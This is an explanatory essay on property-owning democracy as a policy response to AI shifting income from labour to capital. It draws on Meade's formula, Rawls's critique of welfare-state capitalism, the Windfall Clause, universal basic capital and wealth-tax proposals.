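# Property-owning democracy as a response to AI-driven concentration of capital

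## Why automation makes ownership matter: Meade's argument and the AI economy

In a property-owning democracy, private citizens own the productive capital, and law and taxation keep that ownership widely spread. Capital here means everything productive apart from human work, including land, factories, machines, software, data centres, and the company shares that give people a claim on them. The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, while the capital share goes to owners as profit, interest and rent.

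Most households live on wages, and a small minority owns most of the capital, so a shift of income from work to ownership moves money towards people who already have the most. The British economist James Meade, in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), feared that automation would cause such a shift, and proposed spreading ownership in response. The philosopher John Rawls later preferred Meade's idea to the capitalist welfare state. AI has revived interest in it, because software and robots able to do nearly all paid work would shift much more income from work to ownership than the machines of 1964 could.

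The phrase "property-owning democracy" is older than Meade and comes from the British right. Noel Skelton, a Scottish Unionist politician, coined it in 1923. He wanted workers to have a stake in property, partly so that they would have a reason to resist socialism. Anthony Eden, a future prime minister, revived the slogan for the Conservatives in 1946. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government gave it the meaning most British people remember by selling council houses to their tenants and shares in state companies to the public. This tradition creates more small owners but mostly leaves large fortunes alone. Meade used the same phrase, but he wanted to make the whole distribution of wealth more equal by taxing large fortunes as well as helping small savers, and he wanted the state to own some of the capital.

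### Meade's argument

Meade started from the two functions of a wage. Employers use it to judge how scarce labour is and to decide where to use people and where to use machines. It also determines what the worker earns. A wage that guides employers well may not be enough to live on.

Meade's starkest example was Mauritius, a sugar island where a few estate owners held most of the best land and the population was growing by 3 per cent a year. With so many workers and so little land, efficiency required very low wages, because weeding by hand or starting a tea industry would be worthwhile only if labour was cheap. In the extreme case, where one more worker adds nothing to output, the efficient wage is zero. The island then produces as much as it can, and nearly all of the output goes to the "sugar barons".

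A rich industrial country has a milder version of the same problem. Competing employers take on workers until the last one adds just as much to output as the wage costs. Economists call that addition the marginal product of labour, and it can be far below output per head. Suppose ten people run a plant that turns out £1,000 of goods an hour, and the tenth adds £20. Each earns about £20, the payroll is £200, and £800 is left for the owners. Now better machines double the output, but a tenth worker adds only £10. Output per head has doubled, wages have halved, and the owners' part has gone from 80 per cent to 95. (The numbers are invented; the mechanism is Meade's.)

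Meade thought this outcome was possible but not certain. Automation would surely raise output per head. It might also lower the marginal product of labour, depending on how many workers the new machines needed relative to the number looking for work. Whether wages fell or only lagged behind output, the owners' share would grow. He thought the harder question was what to do when output is enormous "but practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners", and that people who wondered what to do with the coming leisure had missed it.

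How much this matters depends on who owns the property, and Meade wrote the dependence down. Let *q* be the labour share, *p* the part of all property income that goes to some group, and *l* the part of all earnings that goes to the same group. The group's share of total income, *i*, is then

$$i = p(1-q) + lq$$

For the richest 5 per cent of people in the United Kingdom in 1959, ranked by total income, Meade estimated *p* at 66 per cent and *l* at 17 per cent. He put the labour share at about 85 per cent and calculated the effect of a fall to 75 per cent. The last row below, which is not Meade's, extends his arithmetic to a labour share of 25 per cent.

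| Labour share (*q*) | From property, in points | From earnings, in points | Income share of the richest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 9.9 | 14.5 | 24% |
| 75% | 16.5 | 12.8 | 29% |
| 25% (not Meade's) | 49.5 | 4.3 | 54% |

Rearranging the formula as *i* = *p* − (*p* − *l*)*q* shows more clearly where policy can act. With Meade's figures, each ten-point fall in the labour share raises the top 5 per cent's share of national income by almost five points, and the whole effect comes from the gap between *p* and *l*. If property were no more concentrated than earnings, so that *p* was also 17 per cent, *q* would drop out and the top group would get 17 per cent of income however far automation reduced the labour share. A property-owning democracy tries to weaken the effect by reducing *p*.

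The 54 per cent is probably too low because it holds *p* fixed. As earnings shrink, the people with the highest incomes are increasingly those with the most property. In another of Meade's tables, which does not rank people by total income, 5 per cent of the population receives 92 per cent of property income. The formula also counts education as labour, although part of a trained person's pay is a return on the money and time spent on training. Meade cited American figures for 1957 in which education made up 40 per cent of physical and educational capital combined. Education is the only kind of capital that ordinary people hold in quantity, and AI that does skilled work cheaply would reduce its value.

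Meade called the end point of automation the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise," in which a few owners are immensely rich, a small crew runs the automated factories, and everyone else competes for work as butlers and kitchen maids. He considered four ways to avoid it.

A trade union state would keep wages high through union pressure or by law. Meade objected that employers would then hire fewer people for any given stock of machines. If the high wage covered only the automated industries, the workers shut out of them would crowd into the remaining jobs and drive down pay there. If it covered every job, some people would have no work. Governments and unions could share out the work by shortening hours. Meade thought this was the best version, but it would still stop people from doing things for one another that both sides wanted.

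A welfare state, which taxes the incomes of the rich to supplement those of the poor, would avoid this because wages could stay as low as efficiency required. Meade preferred it to wage-fixing for that reason, but he objected that a heavily automated economy would need tax rates high enough to weaken the incentive to work, save and take risks. He also objected that evening out incomes would leave the distribution of property unchanged, along with the security and bargaining power that property brings.

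That left the two remedies that change ownership itself. In Meade's property-owning democracy every citizen would hold a moderate amount of private capital, pooled through investment trusts and similar funds, and would draw a large part of their income from it, so that paid work became more a matter of choice. In his socialist state the government would own the capital and could pay everyone an equal dividend out of the profits. He wanted some of each, and his programme mixes them:

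1. death duties that rise with the total each heir has so far received in gifts and inheritances;
2. the same tax on gifts between living people;
3. a progressive annual tax on wealth, producing a budget surplus with which to pay off national debt or buy public investments;
4. help for small savers, through profit-sharing schemes, suitable investment trusts and the purchase of municipal houses by their tenants in instalments;
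5. education policies that equalise the chances of children of equal innate ability;
6. lower fertility among people with low earning capacity relative to high earners, through easy access to contraception for everyone and a heavier tax burden on high earners without children.

The house purchases in the fourth item resemble what Thatcher later did, but they are only one part of one item on Meade's list. The sixth item is eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. Meade called himself "a believer in Eugenics", though he ruled out compulsion. He reasoned that once reform had removed unfair obstacles, earnings would track inborn ability more closely and so could guide policy on family size. His diagnosis and the other five items don't depend on eugenics, so a modern version can drop it entirely.

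Meade wrote that the programme's measures were needed mostly to supplement the welfare state, which he did not mean them to replace. He also wrote that they were already needed, before any further automation.

### Whether the argument holds for AI

Meade's forecast was conditional, and for AI the condition turns largely on one quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It measures how readily firms swap people for machines when people become relatively dearer. If wages rise by 10 per cent compared with the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about two. In the standard production function with a constant elasticity *σ*, capital *K* and labour *L*, the two kinds of income stand in the ratio

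$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where *A* is a constant. Take an economy with a capital share of 30 per cent and double the capital per worker. With an elasticity of one half, the capital share falls to about 18 per cent, because the extra machines are short of people to run them and their earnings drop faster than their number grows. With an elasticity of two, it rises to about 38 per cent. At exactly one, nothing moves.

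*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay that the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in December 2025, takes up the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth, left alone, concentrates without limit. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, since most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour so far are below one. Hammers lose value when there are not enough hands to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered their own returns and raised other people's wages. A literature review that they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found this pattern to be robust for the United States. But if robots can do every job, labour is no longer a bottleneck. More capital then no longer corrects the imbalance, and capital's share of income heads towards 100 per cent.

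Meade guessed that automation would lower the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, whereas the AI case assumes an elasticity above one. He pictured a fixed crew minding each automated machine, which would make it harder to substitute one for the other. His argument still holds, because a burst of labour-saving invention can cut the labour share at any elasticity. But when the elasticity is below one, capital accumulation pushes the labour share back up, so the share keeps falling only if invention continues fast enough to offset this. When it is above one, accumulation also lowers the labour share, which makes the problem more lasting in the AI case than in the one Meade described.

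Trammell and Patel's figures for the United States suggest how unequal the starting point would be. They use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

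But people hold different kinds of wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate, typically their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest 50 per cent, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or running robots. Company shares would gain much more, but they are very unequally distributed, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no shares at all. Some of the fastest-growing AI firms are not on the stock market. Privately held firms now have 19 per cent of US corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and small investors mostly cannot buy into them. A nation of homeowners would meet Thatcher's Conservative idea of a property-owning democracy but could still own very little of what AI makes valuable.

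In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but not that it would raise it to 100 per cent. He argues that labour's share would fall to zero only if people had no comparative advantage in any remaining task, or if the return on capital stayed permanently above what savers demand, however much capital there was. Fast progress makes the second condition less likely, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete and investors have to earn back that loss. Albrecht thinks the capital share could well settle at 50, 60 or 70 per cent. He also objects to the steep global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose, because a tax that shrinks the stock of machines lowers wages as long as workers still gain from having more machines around them.

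This is a good reply to the claim about 100 per cent, but it weakens Meade's argument much less, because he never needed capital's share of income to go that high. If capital's share were 50 or 70 per cent, his formula, with British figures for 1959, would give the richest 5 per cent of people 42 or 51 per cent of all income respectively, compared with 24 per cent at the time. The objection about taxes is more serious for a property-owning democracy, since most ways of spreading capital involve taxing someone's capital.

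The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a different reply in *Dos Capital*. He grants that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but disputes the premises. He doubts that people would still control AI systems that can outdo them at everything, or that courts and property titles from before the change would still bind anyone. He also doubts that inequality would matter much if everyone were rich, except that great wealth turns into power. The doubt about control is hard to answer, because a share certificate is worth something only while somebody enforces it. But the same is true of a tax bill or an entitlement to benefits, so this is no reason to prefer those to ownership. All of these policies assume that human institutions still work.

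The problem can appear without full automation. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, modelled an economy in which people still work and move at random between high-skilled and low-skilled status. "Incomplete markets" here means that people cannot buy insurance against losing their skilled status, so they save as a buffer, and some have very little saved. Firms choose how far to automate. Bayraktar compared the long-run state of this economy with and without automation.

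In the favourable scenario, automation raises productivity a lot and makes little existing equipment obsolete. Total consumption rises from 1.246 to 1.474 in the model's units, or 18 per cent, and the capital stock grows by more than half. Yet consumption by low-skilled households with little wealth falls from 0.844 to 0.702, or about 17 per cent, because their wages fall and they own almost nothing that gains. In a harsher scenario, with weaker productivity gains and more obsolescence, total consumption falls by half. Bayraktar chose the main parameters to build scenarios rather than estimating them, so neither result is a forecast. The favourable scenario does show that automation can produce a large gain for the economy and a loss for its poorest workers, even without robots replacing everyone.

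In one of Bayraktar's side experiments, raising the share of automation profits that goes to domestic asset holders from zero to 60 per cent in the harsher scenario increased total consumption only from 0.602 to 0.611. It did not rescue poor households, because people receive returns in proportion to the assets they already have. The warning for policy is that keeping AI companies in national hands does not by itself spread their ownership among citizens.

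### What has happened to the labour share so far

The latest American figures are the lowest on record. In the third quarter of 2026 workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of US businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the least since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives pay and benefits as a percentage of all domestic income, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that figure is below half. (Meade's 85 per cent was a share of personal incomes in Britain, a different quantity, and a direct comparison would exaggerate the fall.)

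The timing of this decline does not fit well with the idea that AI is fulfilling Meade's prediction, because most of it happened before chatbots were in wide use. The business series stood at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960, and Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts it at mostly 54 to 57 per cent since 2010. AI may have caused the latest percentage point or two of the decline, but it cannot have caused the first ten. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, spoke in November 2026 of "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

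Some economists go further and doubt that machines replacing people explains much of the past rise in the capital share. They argue that part of the rise came from housing, because national accounts credited more income to homeowners as homes became more expensive. Trammell and Patel cite Matthew Rognlie's finding that, with housing excluded and depreciation properly counted, the capital share in twentieth-century Britain and France moved in the opposite direction to the capital stock, as one would expect if machines still required workers. However, housing cannot fully explain the recent lows in the American labor share, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes owner-occupied homes from its business series. Where housing does explain the rise in the capital share, Meade's formula overstates the danger, since homes are spread more evenly than shares.

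The other suspected cause of the decline is markups, the margin that firms with market power can charge above their costs. How much of the decline they account for is still in dispute. If they account for a lot of it, competition policy is part of the remedy, and Barr's worry that AI will strengthen a handful of winning companies becomes more pressing. Ownership would matter no less, because the profit from a markup goes to shareholders just as the return on a machine does, and in the United States more than four people in ten hold no shares.

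## Deciding between spreading ownership and taxing to pay benefits

A government that expects AI to move income from workers to owners could leave ownership as it is, tax the owners and pay the money out as benefits. People with no shares would then still have an income. Meade doubted that this would be enough, because it would need high tax rates and would leave security and bargaining power with the owners. Rawls went further in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), arguing that such an economy, which he called welfare-state capitalism, is unjust even when its benefits are generous.

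### Rawls's three tests

Rawls's theory starts from a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or education. Williamson and O'Neill (2009) explain in *Property-Owning Democracy and the Demands of Justice* that Rawls thought these people would put equal basic liberties first, then fair opportunity, then a limit on inequality, and would not let a society trade an earlier principle for a later one. Rawls drew three tests for an economic system from these principles.

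Everyone in a democracy may vote, campaign and stand for office, but those rights are worth more to someone who can also finance a party. These political liberties have their "fair value" when wealth does not decide how much influence a citizen has. Rawls thought welfare-state capitalism fails to secure this fair value because it lets a few people own most of the productive assets, and control of the economy brings control of much of politics.

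*Fair equality of opportunity* means that two children with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. Rawls granted that welfare states care about this, but thought they do not adopt the policies it requires.

The strictest version of reciprocity is the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as it can be. It would allow the founders of AI companies to hold huge fortunes if every more equal arrangement would leave the poorest with less. Welfare-state capitalism promises only a decent minimum, so the state could keep its promise even if output grew tenfold and all the growth went to shareholders.

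Rawls compared five kinds of regime, which the essay *A property-owning democracy* lists with extracts from the book. He concluded that laissez-faire capitalism, Soviet-style state socialism and the welfare state all fail to satisfy his principles of justice. Property-owning democracy and liberal socialism, a democratic market economy in which the main productive assets are publicly or socially owned, can both satisfy them. Rawls thought the choice between the two should depend on each country's circumstances, though the philosopher William Edmundson has since argued that Rawls's principles favour socialism.

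On this account, a property-owning democracy differs from a welfare state in when it acts. A welfare state transfers income at the end of each period to people who have too little, while a property-owning democracy spreads productive assets and skills at the beginning, so that fewer people need the transfer.

### How much of Rawls's case stands

O'Neill concluded in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009) that, of the three charges, only the one about reciprocity requires dispersed capital to answer it.

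His argument here is about power and status. Suppose a small elite makes all the decisions about investment and production, and the state then taxes and transfers until everyone has the same income. The elite still decides what firms make and what jobs exist, and the transfers cannot redistribute that power. They may even do harm, if people who live on them come to see themselves as passive beneficiaries. Rawls's difference principle covers positions of authority and the social conditions of self-respect as well as money, so equalising money is not enough to satisfy it. In an AI economy, the elite would probably be the people who decide which data centres to build and what the models in them are for.

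O'Neill thinks that heavy taxes on inheritances and gifts, together with excellent public schools, could achieve equality of opportunity by giving children of all classes the same prospects, even if capital were very unequally held within each generation. The philosopher Samuel Freeman disagrees, because he takes opportunity to include a continuing chance to control capital. O'Neill replies that Rawls meant the chance to reach any position from any starting point, however unequal the positions are. Full automation would weaken O'Neill's answer in one respect, because schools equalise prospects by giving people skills to sell, and they could do much less to equalise them once nobody would pay for those skills.

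On political liberty, O'Neill objects that Rawls never explained why a state could not insulate politics from money. It could fund parties publicly, cap donations and ban companies from spending on campaigns without changing who owns what. Rawls recommended measures like these when he answered socialist critics. O'Neill points out that it is contested whether such measures always fail in a very unequal society, and that Rawls did not argue that they do. He also mentions a socialist argument that private owners can always constrain a government by threatening to withdraw their investment. If that threat rules out welfare-state capitalism, it may rule out property-owning democracy as well.

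O'Neill also objects to the comparison itself, because Rawls's welfare state is close to a straw man. The post-war governments of Sweden and Britain did more than top up low incomes, and public education spreads human capital before anyone enters the market. A property-owning democracy would still need public health care and disability benefits, since no grant of shares can replace them. The practical decision, as Meade also saw it, is therefore how much dispersed ownership to add to a welfare state.

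### Thomas's republican version

Alan Thomas defends the same institutions with a different idea of freedom. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. In *Republic of Equals*, Thomas argues that an economy in which every citizen has access to capital makes it structurally impossible for one person to dominate another in the market. The review article *Property-owning democracy as an alternative to capitalism* (2020) describes the book as an attempt to join this tradition to Rawls's theory.

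An income from capital lets someone leave a bad employer, but so does a basic income, a regular and unconditional payment from the state. The difference is that the legislature could stop the basic income, and a republican may or may not count that dependence as domination. Power that citizens jointly control through elections does not dominate them, so if democratic control works, cash can be as good as capital. Thomas's argument favours capital over cash only to the extent that democratic control is unreliable.

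In *Discussion of Republic of Equals at Pea Soup* (2017), Thomas recalls that a generally sympathetic reviewer could not see the point of distinguishing predistribution, which changes who owns or earns what before taxes and benefits, from ordinary redistribution. The doubt is reasonable, and it is correct if we consider only incomes.

### When few people work

Rawls wrote for a society in which most adults have jobs, and he did not think the state owed an income to people who chose not to work. In *The priority of right and ideas of the good* (1988), he wrote that people who surf all day at Malibu "must find a way to support themselves" and have no claim on public funds.

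Rawls suggested counting leisure among the goods that a just society distributes. If the standard working day is eight hours, a surfer who refuses to work has eight more hours of leisure than a worker. Rawls would treat those hours as equal in value to everything the least advantaged receive, so the surfer is owed nothing more. But this result depends on the standard working day. If AI shortens it to two hours, the surfer has only two extra hours of leisure, and if there are no jobs, the surfer has none. His argument therefore gives no reason to refuse support to people whose labour nobody wants.

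Reciprocity is harder to preserve. Rawls wanted citizens to have enough productive means to be "fully cooperating members of society", and most people have cooperated by working. Someone who owns capital still contributes something to production, which gives ownership an advantage over benefits. A sceptic can answer that if the state handed out the shares, the dividends are still public money and the surfer still lives off them. Rawls's remark does not settle that dispute.

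His case doesn't depend on settling that question, because the arguments about political influence and the power of owners apply whether or not anyone works. In an automated economy, the case would rely more on those arguments, and the policy would have to do more to satisfy them. O'Neill ties self-respect to having some part in shaping one's economic surroundings, which a quarterly dividend from an index fund without voting rights would hardly provide.

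### The Windfall Clause

Some proposals would share AI income without changing who owns the companies. The best known relies on a promise. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI firms commit themselves, before any of them is close to enormous profits, to donate part of such profits for the benefit of humanity. The obligation depends on the firm's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and works like income tax brackets:

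| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The paper's example is a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profit.

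Although that donation is immense, it would come to only about $49 a year each if shared among ten billion people. The total owed also depends heavily on how many firms share the profits. Suppose AI profits reach half of gross world product. One firm earning them all would owe $58 trillion, ten equal firms would owe $22 trillion between them, and a hundred equal firms would owe only about $1 trillion. The clause is therefore a remedy for one company coming to dominate the world economy, but it would do little about the broader shift from labour to capital that worried Meade.

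The clause is attractive because firms might sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that for a firm with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, owing that sum every year from 2060 onwards has an expected present cost of about $649 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think the commitment would be lawful because American courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could expect at the time. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the consent of individual firms rather than the political majorities required for tax reform. It can also send money across borders, which most taxes don't.

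The danger is that the firm may break its promise. The promise costs little at first because it will probably never fall due, but if it does, it becomes very expensive, and by then the firm is one of the richest organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could close some loopholes, but concede that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a firm that deliberately ignores it.

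In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning's main objection to taxing to pay benefits, including a basic income, is that by the time the benefits are needed, the people who control the AI economy may be too powerful for everyone else to make them pay. They want to distribute productive capital, AI tools and skills before that happens. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

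The precedent is weaker than it looks for an economy without jobs, because much of what the veterans received was education, which helped them earn wages. The objection also conflates when to act with what to hand out. Huang and Manning themselves say that a basic income could count as predistribution if it came early enough. And owners who would resist a large tax would presumably also resist a large transfer of shares. Still, the point about timing is sound, and it counts against any plan to wait for mass unemployment to create the political will.

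### The same incomes with different owners

Suppose a government does act early. Does it matter for people's incomes whether it hands out capital or taxes capital and hands out cash? *Universal basic capital* means giving every citizen income-producing assets, such as company shares, to own. Take an economy with no wages left, in which person *i* owns capital *k<sub>i</sub>*, the average holding is *k̄*, and capital earns a return *r*. If the state taxes capital income at rate *τ* and pays everyone an equal share of the revenue, that person's income is

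$$(1-\tau)\,r k_i + \tau\, r \bar{k}$$

If the state instead takes the fraction *τ* of everyone's capital once and divides it equally, the person owns (1 − *τ*)*k<sub>i</sub>* + *τk̄* and earns *r* on it, which is the same amount. With a return of 5 per cent, an average holding of $400,000 and a *τ* of 40 per cent, someone who started with nothing gets $8,000 a year either way, and someone who started with $4 million gets $128,000. (The figures are invented.)

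In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find the same equivalence in a fuller model that includes wages and payments for AI services. Transformative AI here means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work. Thomas's reviewer was right to the extent that predistribution and redistribution can, in theory, give the same people the same amount of money.

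Growiec and colleagues expect the two policies to come apart in practice, for three reasons.

The first is evasion. The state has to collect a capital tax every year from people who can move assets abroad or understate what they are worth. Citizens who own shares receive dividends as other shareholders do. (This protection is not complete, because whoever controls a company can shift its profits into another one that the citizens do not own.)

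A shareholder's income rises automatically as capital grows, but a government has to decide to raise a basic income. If a basic income starts at 40 per cent of capital income and rises by 2 per cent a year while capital income grows by 10 per cent, then even without being cut it will be below 9 per cent of capital income after twenty years.

Lobbying makes that outcome more likely, since the owners who pay the tax gain each year the payment lags. Growiec and colleagues call this comparison of incentives speculative and have no data on it, but it is plausible because it assumes only that people dislike paying taxes.

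The equivalence holds for a tax on capital, and other taxes do worse. A tax on wages cannot raise more than total wages, so the most it can raise, as a share of output, goes to zero as capital's share approaches 100 per cent (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *Public finance in the age of AI*). A "token tax" on the use of AI models may not replace the lost revenue, because Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to vanish too, as programs are easy to copy while chips and robots remain scarce.

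Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. A constant consumption tax works like a combined tax on wages and existing wealth, so it collects from the rich when they spend without penalising new investment. This answers much of Albrecht's worry that capital taxes shrink the stock of machines. But according to Growiec and colleagues, it reduces inequality less than a tax on capital. A consumption tax would also miss resources that AI systems use for purposes other than human consumption. If those uses came to dominate the economy, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly, at around 4 per cent in their simple model. They list universal basic capital, public investment funds and windfall clauses as preparations to make before introducing these taxes, partly because shared equity avoids the distortions of taxing the normal return on capital.

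So taxing and paying benefits could work economically. The stronger reasons for spreading ownership concern who could stop the payments.

### How much control citizens get

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the proposals by how far each gives citizens control over the capital itself as well as the income from it. They set aside how the state raises the money and how much it raises. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include robotics. The last column below, which is not from their paper, names the most direct way each kind of payment could end.

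| Scheme | What citizens control | What would end the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the lawmakers who tax and regulate firms | Lawmakers cut it, or firms escape the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund, which owns capital for the public | Those votes, plus the state's rights as a shareholder | A government diverts the returns |
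| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with or without voting rights | A new law cancels the shares, or courts stop enforcing them |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device to direct, stop or destroy particular machines | Someone disables the devices |

The kill switch shows what complete control would mean, and Trammell and Ho admit that it sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous. It would replace the strike by letting owners shut down some of the robots, much as workers can now withhold their labour. The order of the middle rows is uncertain, because a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of scattered small shareholders.

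Trammell and Ho also give three possible reasons for the state not to simply pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. People might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated capital might endanger everyone, in which case each person's shares would also protect other people, and individuals would buy too few. And a state might manage capital more cheaply than individuals, especially if only large investors can buy into private companies. The second reason matters most here because it is close to Rawls's worry about political power, and because unconditional cash does nothing to ensure that ownership spreads.

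### Whether the payments would last

The pessimistic view starts from why states look after their citizens. In Trammell and Ho's historical summary, industry made workers valuable and brought them together in cities, where they could strike if they were denied the vote. Democracy and the welfare state developed under those conditions and might not survive without them. Huang and Manning add that governments now need their citizens' output and taxes, and that a government living on AI revenue would have less reason to listen to the people it paid.

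Trammell and Ho counter that virtually every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not much need, especially the elderly. They see no reason this must end. Rich people pay their taxes partly because other rich people would punish them for cheating, and this could continue without any threat from workers.

Support for the elderly is good evidence that people need not be economically useful to receive support, but it is weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone is useful. Today's pensioners mostly worked, today's workers expect to become pensioners, and both groups vote in states that still depend on labour. Nobody has yet observed what happens when that dependence ends, so neither side can be very confident. Whichever side is right, relying on a single payment that depends on a yearly vote is risky.

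Shares reduce that risk less than their owners might hope, because property rights also depend on the state. O'Neill points out in discussing Rawls that the rules of ownership are made through politics and can be changed the same way. A parliament that could abolish a basic income could also cancel citizens' shares or tax the dividends away. Trammell and Ho are right that shareholders keep their claim on a company that moves abroad, but they then need a foreign court to uphold it.

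A basic income can lose value while lawmakers do nothing, if it isn't indexed, whereas they would have to act openly to take shares away. If citizens hold the same shares as the rich, the rich have a selfish reason to oppose this, because it would also threaten their own holdings. That protection weakens if the law treats citizens' shares as a separate class. Yet Growiec and colleagues think the law must make some such distinction, because universal basic capital stops reducing inequality if people can sell their holdings or accumulate other people's.

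## Choosing where the capital comes from and who holds it

Shares for every citizen have to come from existing holdings or new investment. Citizens can buy them on credit, the state can tax wealth to pay for them or take the shares themselves as tax, and owners can give them away. These methods raise very different amounts, and each partly determines whether individuals or the state end up holding the shares.

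### Buying shares on credit

Louis Kelso, a San Francisco lawyer, wanted to spread ownership without taking anything from existing owners. He and the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958) that machines already did most of the producing, so workers should also earn income from owning capital. Rich people often buy assets with borrowed money and repay the loan from what the assets earn. Kelso thought people without savings could do the same if someone guaranteed their loans.

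If a worker borrows $100 at 5 per cent interest to buy shares that pay $10 a year in dividends, the dividends repay the loan in a little over 14 years, and the worker then owns the shares outright. If the shares pay $6 a year, repayment takes about 37 years, and if they pay $5, the debt never shrinks. The method therefore needs capital that earns clearly more than the interest on the loan, and such capital is usually risky. Kelso wanted government-backed insurance for the loans, which would leave taxpayers covering the failures. If the shares were in an AI company that pays no dividends, the worker would have to sell some of them to repay the loan.

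The idea survives in the United States as the employee stock ownership plan. A trust borrows money to buy shares in a company for the company's employees. Each year the company pays the trust enough to make the loan payments, and the trust moves shares into the employees' accounts as the debt falls. About 6,500 of these plans cover some 15 million people.

Employee ownership seems to have a real but tiny effect on firm performance. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016), in *Employee Ownership and Firm Performance*, pooled 102 samples covering nearly 57,000 firms and found a correlation of about 0.04 between the two. Kim and Ouimet (2014), in *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership*, found that plans holding under 5 per cent of a firm's shares could benefit both workers and other shareholders. Larger plans brought smaller benefits on average, because firms often adopted them to save cash or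 fend off a takeover.

The main risk to workers is that their jobs and their savings depend on the same company. United Airlines employees accepted pay cuts in 1994 in exchange for 55 per cent of the company. It went bankrupt in 2002, and the shares became almost worthless just as many of their holders were losing their jobs.

A bigger problem in an AI economy is that employee ownership does nothing for people without an employer. If a company worth $1.5 trillion gave a tenth of its shares to its 10,000 staff (an invented headcount), each would receive $15 million in shares, and the people whose work its products had replaced would get nothing.

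### Taxing wealth to give young adults a stake

*The Stakeholder Society* (1999), by the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, proposed giving $80,000 in early adulthood to each American citizen who finished high school. An annual tax of 2 per cent on wealth above an exemption would pay for it at first. Later, the estates of recipients who died with enough money would repay the stake with interest, which would cover part of the cost.

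The British economist Anthony Atkinson made a similar proposal in *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015), calling it a minimum inheritance. He would have paid for it with a progressive tax on all the gifts and bequests a person receives over a lifetime, which is essentially the death duty Meade wanted. People who inherit a great deal would fund a grant for everyone, including those who would otherwise inherit nothing.

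Grants like these are often called predistribution, a term that the political scientist Jacob Hacker popularised in 2011. Hacker was thinking more of stronger unions and better-regulated markets than of grants to 21-year-olds. Whether the label fits also depends on the starting point one chooses, since the same grant redistributes wealth between generations and changes what the younger one starts out with.

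About four million Americans turn 21 each year, so giving each of them $80,000 would cost $320 billion a year. Prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so matching the original value today would cost about $640 billion. Ackerman and Alstott would also let people spend their stakes as they liked, and someone who spent $80,000 on a car and holidays would own no productive capital afterwards.

The age limit is a bigger flaw if AI advances quickly. A forty-five-year-old accountant who loses her job the year after the scheme starts gets nothing from it. With four million new recipients a year, only around three in ten of the country's about 270 million adults would have received a stake after twenty years.

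*Realizing Property-Owning Democracy* (2012), by the political theorist Thad Williamson, sets out a broader programme, a twenty-year strategy to build up American households' savings, housing wealth and shares. A rough calculation, not Williamson's, shows how much a wealth tax could raise over that period. The richest 1 per cent of American households held about $55 trillion in late 2025, by the Federal Reserve's estimates. A 2 per cent annual tax on that would raise $1.1 trillion a year, or about $4,100 for each adult. Over twenty years this would come to some $81,000 each before any investment returns, a serious amount for the quarter of Americans who now have no capital. The calculation assumes that the rich neither hide their wealth nor see it shrink.

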